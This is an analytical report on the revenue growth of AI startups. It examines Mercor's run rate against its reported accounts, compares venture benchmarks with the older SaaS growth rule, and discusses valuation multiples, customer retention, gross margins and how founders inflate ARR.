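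Gusto's growth has sped up for five quarters in a row, according to the Chinese item. Its $1 billion is also a stricter figure than the others because it counts revenue earned over the previous year rather than a run rate (Garfinkle, 2026, *Gusto crosses $1 billion in 12-month trailing revenue*).

In *Reaching $100M in Revenue As AI Sales-Led B2B*, Ustinov (2026) found that 17 AI companies that sell to businesses, including Glean, reached $100 million in revenue in under three years. Like Stripe, he looked only at companies that succeeded.

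### What Mercor sells

Mercor's three founders started the company in January 2023 to match Indian engineers with startups, according to *Mercor*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. They later moved into recruiting experts such as lawyers, doctors and scientists for AI developers.

Suppose an AI developer wants its model to draft better contracts. Mercor's software interviews lawyers by video for about 20 minutes and compares their answers with their résumés. The lawyers it selects then write sample contracts, grade the model's drafts, or write rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer must contain. The developer uses this material to train and test the model, and pays Mercor, which pays the lawyers and keeps the rest.

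According to Contrary Research, Mercor also builds environments where AI agents can practise tasks. Mercor expanded that business in July by buying Deeptune, which makes simulated copies of office software.

Sacra says experts earn more than $85 an hour on average. If that is two-thirds of what customers pay, customers are charged about $128 an hour. At that rate, June's billings of about $167 million would cover 1.3 million hours of work, or about ten hours a week from each of the 30,000 contractors Sacra says are active in a typical week.

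To double its revenue from this work, Mercor must supply twice as many hours or charge more for each one, whereas a software company can add a subscriber with almost no extra labour. This Week in Startups' *TeraWulf at the door* describes Mercor as, in effect, a next-generation staffing agency.

### From $1 million to $2 billion

Most of the run rates in the table below come from Latka's *Mercor revenue, valuation & funding* (2026), an entry in a database of company revenues. Sacra provides the figures for the end of 2024 and 2025, and its own estimate for October 2026. The starting point comes from The Information, a technology news site, which reported in spring 2025 that Mercor had grown from $1 million to $100 million in 11 months.

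| Date | Run rate | Average monthly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $1 million | |
| December 2024 | $34.6 million | 56% |
| February 2025 | $75 million | 47% |
| March 2025 | $100 million | 33% |
| September 2025 | $500 million | 31% |
| December 2025 | $760 million | 15% |
| February 2026 | $1 billion | 15% |
| June 2026 | $2 billion | 19% |
| October 2026 | $3 billion (estimate) | 11% |

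Mercor's percentage growth was fastest when the company was small. It picked up again in the first half of 2026, then appears to have slowed.

The October figure needs caution because Sacra doesn't explain how it made the estimate. It is higher than Mercor's own forecast of $2.8 billion by the end of December, which 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting.

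The sources also disagree about earlier dates. Mercor took 26 months to grow from $1 million to $2 billion on the dates used here, compared with the 24 months Foody gives. Sacra puts Mercor at $1 million by the end of 2023, which would make the rise about 30 months.

SiliconANGLE (2025), citing TechCrunch, gives a run rate of over $450 million for September 2025, and Contrary Research gives $450 million for October. Both figures are close enough to Latka's $500 million that the difference matters little. However, a summary of a Forbes article in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mercor News & Updates* puts the run rate at $1 billion in September. Lazarus also dates the first $1 billion to 2025 in one sentence, then quotes Foody as saying it was only four months ago.

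Mercor's accounts make the September date very unlikely. Financial documents seen by The Information show gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from all of 2025, which puts 2025 revenue at about $361 million. A run rate of $1 billion means billing $83 million a month, so Mercor would have billed $333 million from September to December. That would leave $28 million for the first eight months of the year, but Mercor was already billing over $8 million a month by March. The September date could be right only if billings fell sharply afterwards.

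### How $2 billion fits with $614 million

Mercor's $2 billion run rate reflects June's billings alone, so the company did not need $1 billion in revenue over six months to reach it. Sacra's figure for the end of 2025 implies billings of about $63 million in December. The table shows two invented paths for monthly billings, from $65 million in January to $167 million in June.

| Month (2026) | Steady percentage growth | Slower start, faster finish |
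|---|---|---|
| January | $65 million | $65 million |
| February | $79 million | $70 million |
| March | $95 million | $84 million |
| April | $114 million | $99 million |
| May | $138 million | $129 million |
| June | $167 million | $167 million |
| Total | $658 million | $614 million |

The two figures are compatible. Assuming steady growth gives a total 7% higher than the revenue in the documents, but assuming a slightly slower start gives exactly that revenue. The run rate would then pass $1 billion in March, about four months before Foody's interview.

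But the run rate makes Mercor look much larger than its actual sales do. Its gross revenue for all of 2025 and the first half of 2026 totaled only $975 million, so the figure for the 12 months to June must have been lower than that, less than half the run rate. Gusto had already passed $1 billion by the same 12-month measure in May, so it was still the larger company by actual sales, although Mercor's headline figure was twice as high.

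The 70% increase can also be misleading, because 茄子 describes it as year-on-year growth, while The Information compares half of 2026 with the whole of 2025. Growth from the first half of 2025 must have been many times higher, since Mercor's run rate was $100 million in March 2025.

### What is left after paying the experts

The Next Web reports that contractors receive 60% to 70% of Mercor's billings. At a $2 billion run rate, Mercor keeps $600 million to $800 million a year. In July, Mercor was discussing a $20 billion valuation with investors, which is 10 times gross revenue but 25 to 33 times net revenue.

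Contractor pay can be used as a rough check on the run rate. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $122 million a month, or 73% of June's billings. This share is slightly above the reported range, but billings had probably risen again by July.

Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子's account of the documents. At 33%, a $2 billion run rate produces $660 million a year in gross profit. A SaaS company with an 80% margin would need a run rate of $825 million to make the same gross profit.

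At a 27% margin, counting Mercor's net revenue instead of its gross revenue cuts its run rate by 73% but delays the $30 million milestone by only about four months. Its gross run rate passed $30 million in about December 2024 and reached $111 million, equivalent to $30 million net, around April 2025.

Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If contractor pay remains its main direct cost, that pay would have to fall from about two-thirds of revenue to less than half by 2030. Mercor could pay experts less or charge customers more, but competition from rivals such as Surge AI and Scale AI makes both harder. It could also build training data or a simulated environment once and sell it to several customers, which would bring its economics closer to those of a software company.

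### A few very large customers

AI model developers provided $559 million of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about 91%. All other customers provided $55 million. The largest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Mercor also sells to newer developers such as Thinking Machines Lab.

Mercor expects AI startups and large companies outside the AI industry to provide more of its revenue than the model developers by 2028, and the developers' share to fall below a third by 2030. Its fundraising material already lists the bank Citi and the investment firm Blue Owl as customers.

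If Mercor's revenue from model developers stayed at its level in the first half of 2026, its revenue from other customers would have to grow tenfold to match it. If the developers keep spending more, revenue from other customers will have to grow by more than that.

Individual projects can also affect the run rate substantially. Sacra says some employ more than 5,000 contractors. At ten hours a week and $128 an hour, a project with 5,000 contractors adds about $330 million to the run rate, a sixth of June's total. Mercor would lose all of that when the project ended, even if the customer was satisfied.

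In March 2026, hackers stole Mercor data through a compromised open-source library, and Meta paused all its work with the company. Mercor's run rate still doubled by June. Foody says every leading AI developer has expanded its work with Mercor since March, but that is hard to reconcile with Meta's pause, which was still in effect in July.

### Is Mercor a fair example of Stripe's finding?

Mercor's $2 billion, which Lazarus calls ARR, is mostly payment for work that experts did in the month measured, so it differs from software subscription revenue. A law firm that subscribes to Clio will normally pay again next month without making a new decision, but an AI developer will pay Mercor again only if it has more work for the experts.

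Mercor's early growth was close to Stripe's medians for leading AI companies. Mercor took 11 to 15 months from its founding to reach $1 million, depending on the source, and about 23 months to reach $30 million. Stripe's medians are 11 months and about 20 months, but Stripe counts from the first sale, so Mercor's times would be somewhat shorter if measured the same way. The growth that drew attention in July 2026 came later, at revenue levels far above those in Stripe's comparison.

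One company can't confirm a median. If the fastest of a hundred companies had grown ten times as fast, the group's median would be the same. Journalists also wrote about Mercor because its growth was exceptional, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast the other companies in such a group grew.

A company evidently did not have to be young and built around AI to grow as fast as Mercor. Its competitor Handshake is 12 years old and began as a job site for college graduates. The Information reports that Handshake's gross run rate from AI training rose from between $5 million and $10 million to nearly $1 billion in a year. That is an increase of roughly a hundredfold or more, about as large as Mercor's in the 11 months to March 2025, and from a higher base. Handshake already had access to many graduates when AI developers began paying for their knowledge.

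Some of Mercor's growth may also have come from business that Scale AI, a competitor, lost. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025, and other customers reportedly stopped working with Scale that month. SiliconANGLE suggests this may have helped Mercor, whose run rate rose about fivefold between March and September.

The July list also counts some of the same spending twice. Anthropic is one of Mercor's largest customers, so part of what Anthropic's users pay it becomes revenue for Mercor. Mercor also buys AI, and spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, according to its November funding announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). The two companies' growth is therefore not independent evidence of demand from outside the AI industry.

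Mercor shows how quickly revenue can grow when a few customers with very large budgets want the same thing. SaaS companies usually had to win thousands of customers to reach a similar size. Mercor's automated interviews probably helped it hire fast enough to meet demand, although Handshake's growth suggests that demand mattered more than any one company's recruiting method.

### The November funding round

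On 10 November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, twice its October 2025 valuation. The investors include earlier backers Benchmark, Felicis and General Catalyst, as well as Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom.

Investors paid less for each dollar of Mercor's gross run rate in November than in earlier rounds. Mercor's $2 billion valuation in February 2025 was 27 times its run rate, and its $10 billion valuation in October 2025 was 20 to 22 times. The November valuation was 10 times June's run rate, or about 7 times if Sacra's October estimate is right. Based on that estimate and the second quarter's margin, the November valuation would be about 20 times net revenue.

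Foody's announcement gives no revenue figure. He presents the round mainly as a way to bring Mercor's testing and training services to ordinary companies. In *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026), Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, one of the investors, acknowledges that AI developers have been the main buyers so far. He expects that to change as freely available models become good enough for companies to build on.

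Some of the $750 million went to employees who sold their shares, and Mercor has not said how much went to the company.

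## Do investors now judge AI companies by the speed of their revenue?

Many venture investors now say they expect AI startups to gain revenue much faster than SaaS companies did. The very high average valuation of leading AI companies is consistent with that expectation, but Mercor's valuation multiple has fallen since early 2025 even though its revenue has kept growing quickly.

### The older rule for SaaS

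A well-known yardstick for SaaS companies was "triple, triple, double, double, double", or T2D3. Neeraj Agrawal of the venture firm Battery Ventures proposed it in a TechCrunch article, which Battery republished in March 2015. In *Helping Entrepreneurs “Triple, Triple, Double, Double, Double” to a Billion-Dollar Company*, Agrawal (2015) expects a company to take a year or two to reach $2 million of ARR, then triple its ARR in each of the next two years and double it in each of the three after that.

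| Years after reaching $2 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARR | $2 million | $6 million | $18 million | $36 million | $72 million | $144 million |

That is a 72-fold rise in five years, or average growth of 135% a year. Agrawal wrote that a $1 billion valuation is within sight at $144 million in ARR. That valuation would be about seven times ARR.

Agrawal illustrated the rule with seven companies that had roughly followed it, including Salesforce, Workday and Zendesk. All seven were successful enough to go public, so they don't show how many companies aimed for this pace and failed. He also named three SaaS companies that had succeeded by another path.

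Agrawal's rule was demanding even for SaaS leaders. A company that follows it reaches $5 million 22 to 34 months after it starts selling, and $30 million after 45 to 57 months. Stripe's top SaaS companies took a median of well over 60 months to reach $30 million. Its leading AI companies reached $5 million in a median of 24 months, only about as fast as the rule requires. They reached $30 million in about 20 months, far faster than the rule requires, although missing companies distort that figure most.

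### Newer yardsticks for AI companies

*State of AI 2025* (2025), a set of benchmarks from the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners, sorts successful AI startups into two groups. "Supernovas" average $40 million of ARR in their first year and $125 million in their second. "Shooting Stars" average $3 million in their first year, $12 million in their second, $40 million in their third and $103 million in their fourth.

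In the written version, *The State of AI 2025*, Bessemer also proposes replacing T2D3 with "quadruple, quadruple, triple, triple, triple", which it says better describes the Shooting Stars. The rule fits their averages if the first quadrupling ends at $3 million, since the next three steps then give $12 million, $36 million and $108 million. The last tripling would take a company to $324 million in its fifth year, one year beyond the averages on Bessemer's slides.

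The sample has only 20 startups, according to OpenLink Software's *The State of AI 2025*, a summary of the report. One very fast company could therefore raise the average a lot. The slides cite portfolio data as their source, so Bessemer is partly describing companies it chose to back. According to the same summary, Bessemer has invested over $1 billion in AI since 2023.

Some commentators now treat reaching $100 million in revenue within 24 months as the mark of an exceptional AI company. In the newsletter article *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth*, Rike and Buchanan (2026) count the 24 months from commercial launch. By their dates, Lovable reached $100 million in about eight months, Legora (which makes AI software for lawyers) in 18, Sierra in 21 and Cursor in 22.

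| Yardstick | Time to $100 million | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Bessemer's Supernovas | 1.5 years | the fastest of 20 AI startups |
| Rike and Buchanan's threshold | 2 years | well-known successes |
| Bessemer's Shooting Stars | 4 years | steadier startups among the 20 |
| Agrawal's rule | 5.5 to 6.5 years | seven listed SaaS companies |
| Top private cloud companies | just under 7 years | Bessemer's research |

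Lists of this kind depend heavily on the start date they use. *The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined* (Buchanan, 2026) includes Cursor twice, at roughly 12 months and at about 20. It gives Replit 5.5 months, which can't be counted from the company's first sale, because Replit was almost ten years old when coding agents became popular. The list also includes Wiz, a cloud-security company that passed $100 million before ChatGPT came out, so a few companies grew this fast without selling generative AI.

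Ustinov says Glean reached $100 million within three years, but Rike and Buchanan date its founding to 2019 and the milestone to February 2025, about six years later. Both can be right if Ustinov counts from Glean's first sales.

In its benchmarks for younger companies, the venture firm a16z reports that the median AI startup selling to businesses passed $2 million of ARR in its first year of revenue. It raised a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture funding, within nine months of its first revenue. The median consumer startup reached $4.2 million and raised its Series A within eight months. SaaStr, a site for software founders, compares these figures with an older "best in class" benchmark of $1 million in the first year and a Series A after 12 to 18 months.

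The a16z figures come from companies that the firm had "spent significant time with", out of hundreds it had seen in 18 months. Investors usually spend that time on startups they might fund, so the median for all AI startups is probably much lower. *Top 25 % AI startups reach $5+ million ARR in 12 months* also notes that a16z's table can mislead readers.

According to the 2025 post, the firm sorted each column separately, so the startups in the top quarter for revenue may not be the ones in the top quarter for money raised.

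### Do these benchmarks support Stripe's finding?

Venture firms' benchmarks, like Stripe's data, show that leading AI companies grow faster than leading SaaS companies did. Stripe uses payment records, while the venture firms rely mostly on figures that startups give them.

But Stripe's 2025 letter, a16z and both newsletter articles all use Cursor as an example, and Lovable, Sierra and Glean appear almost as often. In a separate article, a16z cites Stripe's comparison at the $5 million revenue milestone to support its claim that AI companies grow faster. An investor who reads both Stripe and a16z may therefore see some of the same evidence twice.

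None of the benchmarks describes ordinary startups. In November 2026, Bessemer and the venture capital publication Newcomer released a ranking of private AI companies to replace Bessemer's Cloud 100. Median ARR growth on the new list was 275%, according to Buchanan, and the average was 480%. Among the nearly 20,000 AI businesses in Stripe's index, median growth was 41%.

Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer's *The AI 100* (2026) calls its selection of companies "part art, part science" and names revenue, valuation and market share among the criteria. Companies chosen partly for high revenue and valuations tend to have grown fast. But speed evidently wasn't decisive, because Stripe ranks fourth even though its net revenue grew by only 41% in the first half of the year.

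### What investors say they require

Bryan Rosenblatt, an a16z investor, said that $2 million of ARR in three months used to be impressive but that "we" now expect it within ten days. Walker (2025), who writes for Carta, called this "rage-bait" in *2M ARR in Ten Days The New AI Standard VCs Demand*. He assumed that "we" meant very large funds investing in AI in San Francisco and almost nobody else, and estimated that more than 95% of venture funds are smaller than these.

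a16z's published standard is less extreme but still far above the SaaS rule. The firm says "10x is the new 3x", meaning the fastest-growing AI software companies now multiply their revenue by more than ten in a year. A company starting at $1 million would reach $100 million after two years of tenfold growth, compared with $9 million after two years of tripling. The firm also says $1 million in the first year, once a classic benchmark for a Series A, is now below the median for the AI companies it has seen at that stage.

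Founders outside AI may face the new standard too. VC Cafe's *The Series A Crunch Just Got Tighter* says investors hold startups in specialized SaaS, online marketplaces and even hardware to the same timelines, though it bases its revenue figures on a16z's. GTMnow, a publication about selling software, objects that customers in different markets take different lengths of time to buy. A hospital may need a year to approve a product that a programmer can buy in a minute, so the same deadline measures different things for each.

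Other investors consider durable growth far more important than very fast growth, according to *More startups are hitting $10M ARR in 3 months than ever before* (Bort, 2026), a TechCrunch article about Stripe's annual letter. These venture capitalists want few customers to cancel and revenue "to stick around and grow, not wobble and crash". Bort names no investors, so the article doesn't show how common this view is.

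For example, one company might have $10 million of ARR and lose 5% of it a month, while another has $6 million and loses 1% a month. If neither wins another customer, after three years the first will have $1.6 million left and the second $4.2 million. To stay ahead, the first company would have to replace about $5 million of revenue in the first year alone.

### What investors pay

Buchanan reports that investors valued AI 100 companies at an average of 57 times ARR, compared with a peak of 34 times for the Cloud 100 in 2021. He argues that the prices look more reasonable after adjusting for growth. The AI 100 companies grew by an average of 480%, and dividing 57 by 4.8 gives 12, while the median company in the 2025 Cloud 100 had a multiple of 20.

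That comparison is uneven if, as seems likely, the 20 is an ordinary multiple that nobody has divided by growth. A more even method is to ask what investors pay for each dollar of ARR that a company will have in a year's time if it keeps growing at the same rate. For a company with a multiple of m and annual growth of g, that is

m / (1 + g)

Buchanan says Cloud 100 companies historically grew by 55% to 100% a year, which gives a range for the older list.

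| Companies | Multiple of current ARR | Assumed growth | Multiple of ARR a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 100, at its average growth | 57 | 480% | 10 |
| AI 100, at its median growth | 57 | 275% | 15 |
| Cloud 100 (2025), fast growth | 20 | 100% | 10 |
| Cloud 100 (2025), slower growth | 20 | 55% | 13 |

Another year of growth at the current rate would remove most or all of the difference between the two lists. Investors in AI companies are therefore paying for growth that hasn't happened yet. If an AI company valued at 57 times ARR only doubled its ARR in the next year, its investors would have paid more than 28 times the new ARR.

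The averages don't show that faster-growing companies get higher multiples within the AI group. The AI 100 values Anthropic at $965 billion, about 15 times the run rate of more than $65 billion that the company reported in July. Its run rate had risen about sevenfold since the end of 2025, but its multiple was about a quarter of the list's average. A few companies with very little revenue, and so very high multiples, could account for much of that average.

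Neither Buchanan's article nor the AI 100 compares companies that grow at different rates but have similar size, gross margin and retention. Without that comparison, it remains unclear how much investors pay for speed itself.

### Who gets the money

Total funding figures show that investors are concentrating their money, but they don't show that investors choose companies by how fast their revenue grows. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI companies received 82.7% of American deal value in the first nine months of 2026. *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances* (Chittum, 2026) finds a similar pattern among younger companies.

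Most of the funding goes to a few very large companies. Madrona, a Seattle venture firm, publishes an annual list of promising private AI companies, and the 45 on its 2026 list have raised $410 billion in total. Bishop (2026), in *Madrona’s annual IA40 list shows an AI industry splitting in two*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the data company Databricks account for 92% of that. The other 42 have raised about $33 billion, or nearly $800 million each on average.

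Madrona's *Introducing the 2026 Intelligent Applications 40* (2026) says that investors increasingly look for "proof of demand, not just proof of capability". One of its examples is the $34.5 billion of debt that Anthropic took on to buy computing power for paying customers. Fast revenue growth can show demand, but so can a large base of existing customers. Databricks was founded in 2013, yet its valuation rose from $134 billion in February to $190 billion in August.

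A startup growing at the old SaaS rates probably finds it harder to raise money than it would have a few years ago. The evidence is indirect, because these figures don't sort startups by growth rate or count those that investors turned down. Fewer deals could mean that investors are rejecting slower companies or that fewer founders are seeking investment. The second explanation is possible because, in the experiment by Kim, Kim and Koning, startups that learned how to reorganize around AI wanted less outside investment.

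Startups that raise money seem to be getting more of it for the same share of the company. The Data Minute, a Carta podcast, discusses data showing that dilution, the share of a company that founders and earlier investors give up in a round, has held steady despite sharply higher valuations. For example, a startup that sells 20% of itself raises $10 million at a $50 million valuation and $20 million at a $100 million valuation. The episode also covers why fundraising now takes longer.

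Missing the new thresholds doesn't rule a company out. Glean took about six years from its founding to reach $100 million and still made the AI 100. Gamma, which makes presentation software, launched in 2022 and reached $100 million in November 2025. Rike and Buchanan point out that it is profitable, which is rare among fast-growing AI startups. A profitable company depends less on what investors think of its growth rate.

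### When speed is a good signal

Fast early revenue can be good evidence that customers want a product, especially if the company spent little to find them. a16z's *The State of Markets* (2026) says AI companies are growing 2.5 times faster than traditional software companies while spending significantly less on sales and marketing. If so, advertising and large sales teams can't easily explain their lead. a16z has a stake in this conclusion, but its ratio is close to the one in Stripe's data, where the median AI business grew 2.7 times as fast as the median SaaS business.

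Speed can also give a company a lasting lead over its rivals. In a September 2026 podcast, a16z partner David George argued that investors' money can now directly improve a product by paying for computing. He said too much money used to harm a software startup, which might hire a thousand people and lose track of its priorities. According to 董's *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑”*, a Chinese account of the podcast, George thinks capital now compounds a leader's advantage. The argument is stronger for companies that train their own models than for those that resell someone else's, because a reseller's rivals can usually buy the same model.

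Revenue is a much weaker signal when a company gets it by selling below cost or will earn it only once. A startup that sells $100 of computing for $50 may attract many customers who will leave when the price rises. An app might sign up 30,000 people at $20 a month when it launches, for an annual run rate of $7.2 million. If 60% of them cancel within a month and nobody replaces them, the run rate falls to $2.9 million.

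Aram Verdiyan of Accolade Partners, which invests in a16z's funds, described a similar case on the podcast. A company leaves a startup accelerator and says it went from nothing to $5 million of ARR in a month. But it has had no renewals, its customers are other startups in the same programme, and the figure is one month's sales multiplied by twelve. He guessed that perhaps one in nine such companies has a few million dollars of real ARR and could be the next Cursor.

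Investors can profit from following a signal even if it is wrong eight times out of nine. If an investor puts the same amount into nine of these companies and eight return nothing, the ninth has to return nine times the amount invested in it to break even. If it returns 50 times that amount, the whole group returns more than five times the money. *Is $100M ARR the New Seed Milestone?*, a newsletter article about fundraising, says that investors are spreading their bets earlier for a chance at the few companies that break out. An investor can therefore believe that durable revenue matters most and still back fast starters before knowing whether their revenue will last.

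George's own test was whether there is market demand for the product. He said that investors can't determine this through financial analysis and have to talk to customers.

### How the yardstick changes founders' behaviour

Public benchmarks put pressure on founders whose companies are doing well by older standards. Walker (2025), in *7 Years to 100M ARR Used to Be Gold Now Its Bronze*, warns that comparisons with the fastest AI companies are dangerous. The fundraising newsletter says that even Shooting Stars can seem to underperform beside Supernovas. It advises founders of slower-growing companies to explain the difference and show investors which parts of the business will last. The 2025 post on a16z's table suggests that the race for revenue partly explains longer working weeks, including the "9-9-6" schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week.

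Founders also have a reason to announce a run rate as soon as it looks impressive. A startup that bills $300,000, $420,000 and $310,000 in three successive months can announce a run rate of $5 million after the second month, although its average over the three months gives a run rate of $4.1 million. A founder can also measure the time to a milestone from a relaunch instead of the original launch, or include one-time sales in ARR.

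These choices raise the standard for other startups. Companies with ordinary growth rarely announce it, so published milestones come mostly from the fastest companies in their best months. Newsletters compile these announcements into benchmarks that investors and founders use to compare other startups.

An investor can correct for some of this by asking for monthly revenue since the first sale, with one-time payments listed separately. Renewals are harder to check early on. When a startup reaches $10 million of ARR within three months of launching, none of its annual customers have had to decide whether to renew.

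## Does fast early revenue last and turn into profit?

Customers cancel AI products more often than SaaS products, especially when the AI product is cheap, and AI companies keep less of each dollar they bill than SaaS companies do. The date a company reaches a revenue milestone doesn't measure either problem, though both eased during 2025.

### How long customers stay

Analysts measure retention in two ways. Gross revenue retention is the share of recurring revenue from a group of customers that remains a year later, after cancellations and downgrades. Net revenue retention also counts what the remaining customers have added. If a group pays $100 a month, then customers paying $20 of that cancel and the rest add $15, gross retention is 80% and net retention is 95%.

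The most detailed comparison is in Poyar's *The AI churn wave*, a study of 2025 data done with ChartMogul, which sells subscription analytics. Poyar used AI to sort about 3,500 software companies by their websites and found roughly 200 AI-native companies and 2,700 SaaS companies that sell to businesses. He then compared retention between the two groups, including only companies with at least $250,000 of ARR.

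| Companies | Gross retention | Net retention |
|---|---|---|
| AI-native, all prices | 40% | 48% |
| AI-native, over $250 a month | 70% | 85% |
| AI-native, $50 to $249 a month | 45% | 61% |
| AI-native, under $50 a month | 23% | 32% |
| SaaS for businesses | not stated | 82% |
| SaaS for consumers | not stated | 49% |

AI products that cost more than $250 a month keep about as much revenue as business SaaS does. Cheap AI products lose more revenue than cheap SaaS products, and the difference is about 20 percentage points for products under $50. Low prices alone therefore don't explain why AI products keep less revenue than SaaS.

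Poyar suggests that the rest of the difference in churn comes partly from AI companies charging people sooner. A SaaS company can let people use its product free for months because an extra user costs it little. An AI company pays for computing each time someone uses its product, so it charges almost immediately. People who would have tried a SaaS product for free become paying customers of an AI product, then cancel. Charging sooner also brings in revenue earlier, which helps an AI startup reach its first milestone.

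ChartMogul's 40% figure may make AI companies' retention look worse than it is, depending on how the figure is annualized. Suppose 100 people subscribe, 50 leave in the first month and the other 50 stay all year. Actual retention is 50%, but compounding the first month's loss over twelve months gives almost zero. This method would understate retention most for fast-growing companies, because many of their customers are in their first months.

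Other surveys give much higher figures. SuccessCoaching's *AI & Pricing* puts AI-native companies at 87% gross retention, better than the market, and 100% net retention. The SaaS CFO's *Your 88% GRR Benchmark Is Gone. The New Median Is 84%* reports Benchmarkit's survey of private business SaaS and AI-native companies, whose combined median gross retention fell from 88% to 84% in 2025.

Benchmarkit's and ChartMogul's samples must differ a lot. Within one sample, median gross retention can't exceed median net retention, yet Benchmarkit's gross figure is higher than ChartMogul's net figure for business SaaS. Comparing ChartMogul's 40% for AI with Benchmarkit's 84% would therefore be misleading. Comparing ChartMogul's own groups is fairer, although 200 AI companies is a small number once Poyar divides them by price. If Stripe's leading AI companies sell more expensive products than the typical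 AI startup, his results also fit Sands's statement that those leaders keep only slightly fewer customers than SaaS companies did.

### How new sales hide cancellations

A company that loses 10% of its existing revenue every month keeps 28% of it after a year (0.9^12), while one that loses 2% a month keeps 78%. ChartMogul's 40% retention figure for AI-native companies is equivalent to losing about 7% a month, and its 23% figure for the cheapest products is equivalent to losing more than 11%.

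It is hard to tell from an early revenue milestone whether a company has high or low churn. Suppose two companies each add $20,000 of new monthly subscriptions every month, but one loses 10% of its existing revenue each month and the other loses 2%. The first reaches an annual run rate of $1 million in its sixth month, and the second in its fifth.

| Run rate after | Losing 10% a month | Losing 2% a month |
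|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $1.7 million | $2.6 million |
| 24 months | $2.2 million | $4.6 million |
| 36 months | $2.3 million | $6.2 million |
| Upper limit | $2.4 million | $12 million |

Growth stops when new sales only replace what customers cancel. If new monthly sales stay at N and the monthly loss rate stays at c, monthly revenue can't grow past N / c. For the first company, that limit is $20,000 / 0.10, or $200,000 a month. It can grow further only by raising its new monthly sales or lowering its loss rate.

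In Poyar's data, some early-stage startups grew by more than 200% in a year even though their net retention was below 40%. But among companies with low retention, three times as many were shrinking as were growing quickly.

### What AI companies keep from each sale

A company with $30 million of revenue and a 25% gross margin makes $7.5 million of gross profit, the same as a company with $10 million of revenue and a 75% margin. With these margins, an AI startup could be years ahead of a SaaS company in reaching $30 million of revenue and still have no more gross profit to spend on staff and research than the SaaS company had at $10 million.

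AI startups have lower margins than SaaS companies because every request uses computing power, which many startups buy from a model developer. Poyar puts SaaS margins at over 80%.

The investment firm ICONIQ surveys roughly 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* (2026) reports the December 2025 results, and ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) reports the spring 2026 results.

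| Gross margin | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) | 2027 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI applications, December survey | 33% | 38% | 45% | |
| All AI products, December survey | 41% | 45% | 52% | |
| All AI products, spring survey | | 45% | 53% | 59% |

Margins have been improving, but the figures for 2026 and 2027 are executives' forecasts. The spring survey also projects a 2027 margin of 60% for applications, according to SaaStr (2026). Going from 45% to 60% in a year would be three times the improvement from 2024 to 2025, so the two surveys may have sorted or sampled companies differently. Many of the companies surveyed also sell other software, while an AI-native startup has no older products to help cover its costs.

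SaaStr attributes the improvement to cheaper computing, larger scale and routing (sending easy requests to small models and only difficult ones to large, expensive models). If a large model costs 10 cents per request and a small one costs 1 cent, sending 80% of requests to the small model cuts the average cost from 10 cents to 2.8. If the company charges 20 cents per request, its gross margin rises from 50% to 86%. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI* (January 2026 edition) reports that many companies already route most of their work this way.

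Costs can also rise as customers use AI for longer tasks. One company in ICONIQ's research budgeted ten cents for each run of an automated workflow, but the cost passed $1.50 as AI agents retried and corrected their work. SaaStr reports that companies in the winter survey spent 20% of their budgets for new products on running models and 23% for products that had scaled up, while the share spent on staff fell from 32% to 26%.

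Low retention and low margins compound each other. A customer who pays $100 a month and has a 10% chance of leaving each month brings in $1,000 on average before leaving. At a 45% margin, that is $450 of gross profit. With a 2% chance of leaving and an 80% margin, the gross profit is $4,000. If winning a customer costs $500, a company with the lower retention and margin loses $50 on the average customer, however quickly its revenue grows.

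A company with a good gross margin can still lose money, most obviously when it trains its own models. Huxiu's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on whether ARR suits AI developers, cites an OpenAI forecast obtained by the Financial Times. OpenAI expects its annual revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but it also expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in over those five years. At Zhipu, a Chinese developer, revenue rose several-fold in the first half of 2026, to 954 million yuan, while its cash shortfall nearly tripled to 3.96 billion yuan. Startups that build on other companies' models avoid most of the research spending needed to develop a model.

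### How companies inflate ARR

In *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty 'ARR'* (Garfinkle, 2025), six venture capitalists say some founders count pilots, one-time deals and contracts not yet in use as ARR. One investor described a defence startup whose founder claimed $325,000 of ARR. When the investor asked about the contract behind it, the founder said it was a two-week pilot and that he had it "on good authority" that the customer would continue.

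Revenue from signed contracts that customers haven't started using is often called contracted ARR. *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR* (Palazzolo) reports that some AI startups pitch investors on this figure or on their sales pipeline, which is business they hope to win. In April 2026, Scott Stevenson, founder of the legal AI company Spellbook, called contracted ARR "a huge scam in AI startups" (lesbarclays, 2026, *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics*).

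Contracted revenue was a reasonable guide for SaaS companies because 80% to 90% of it typically became live annual recurring revenue. Some AI contracts let customers leave after three months, and Poyar says 70% to 80% of those customers do. At those rates, $1 million of signed contracts would leave an AI company with $200,000 to $300,000 of live revenue, compared with $800,000 to $900,000 for a SaaS company.

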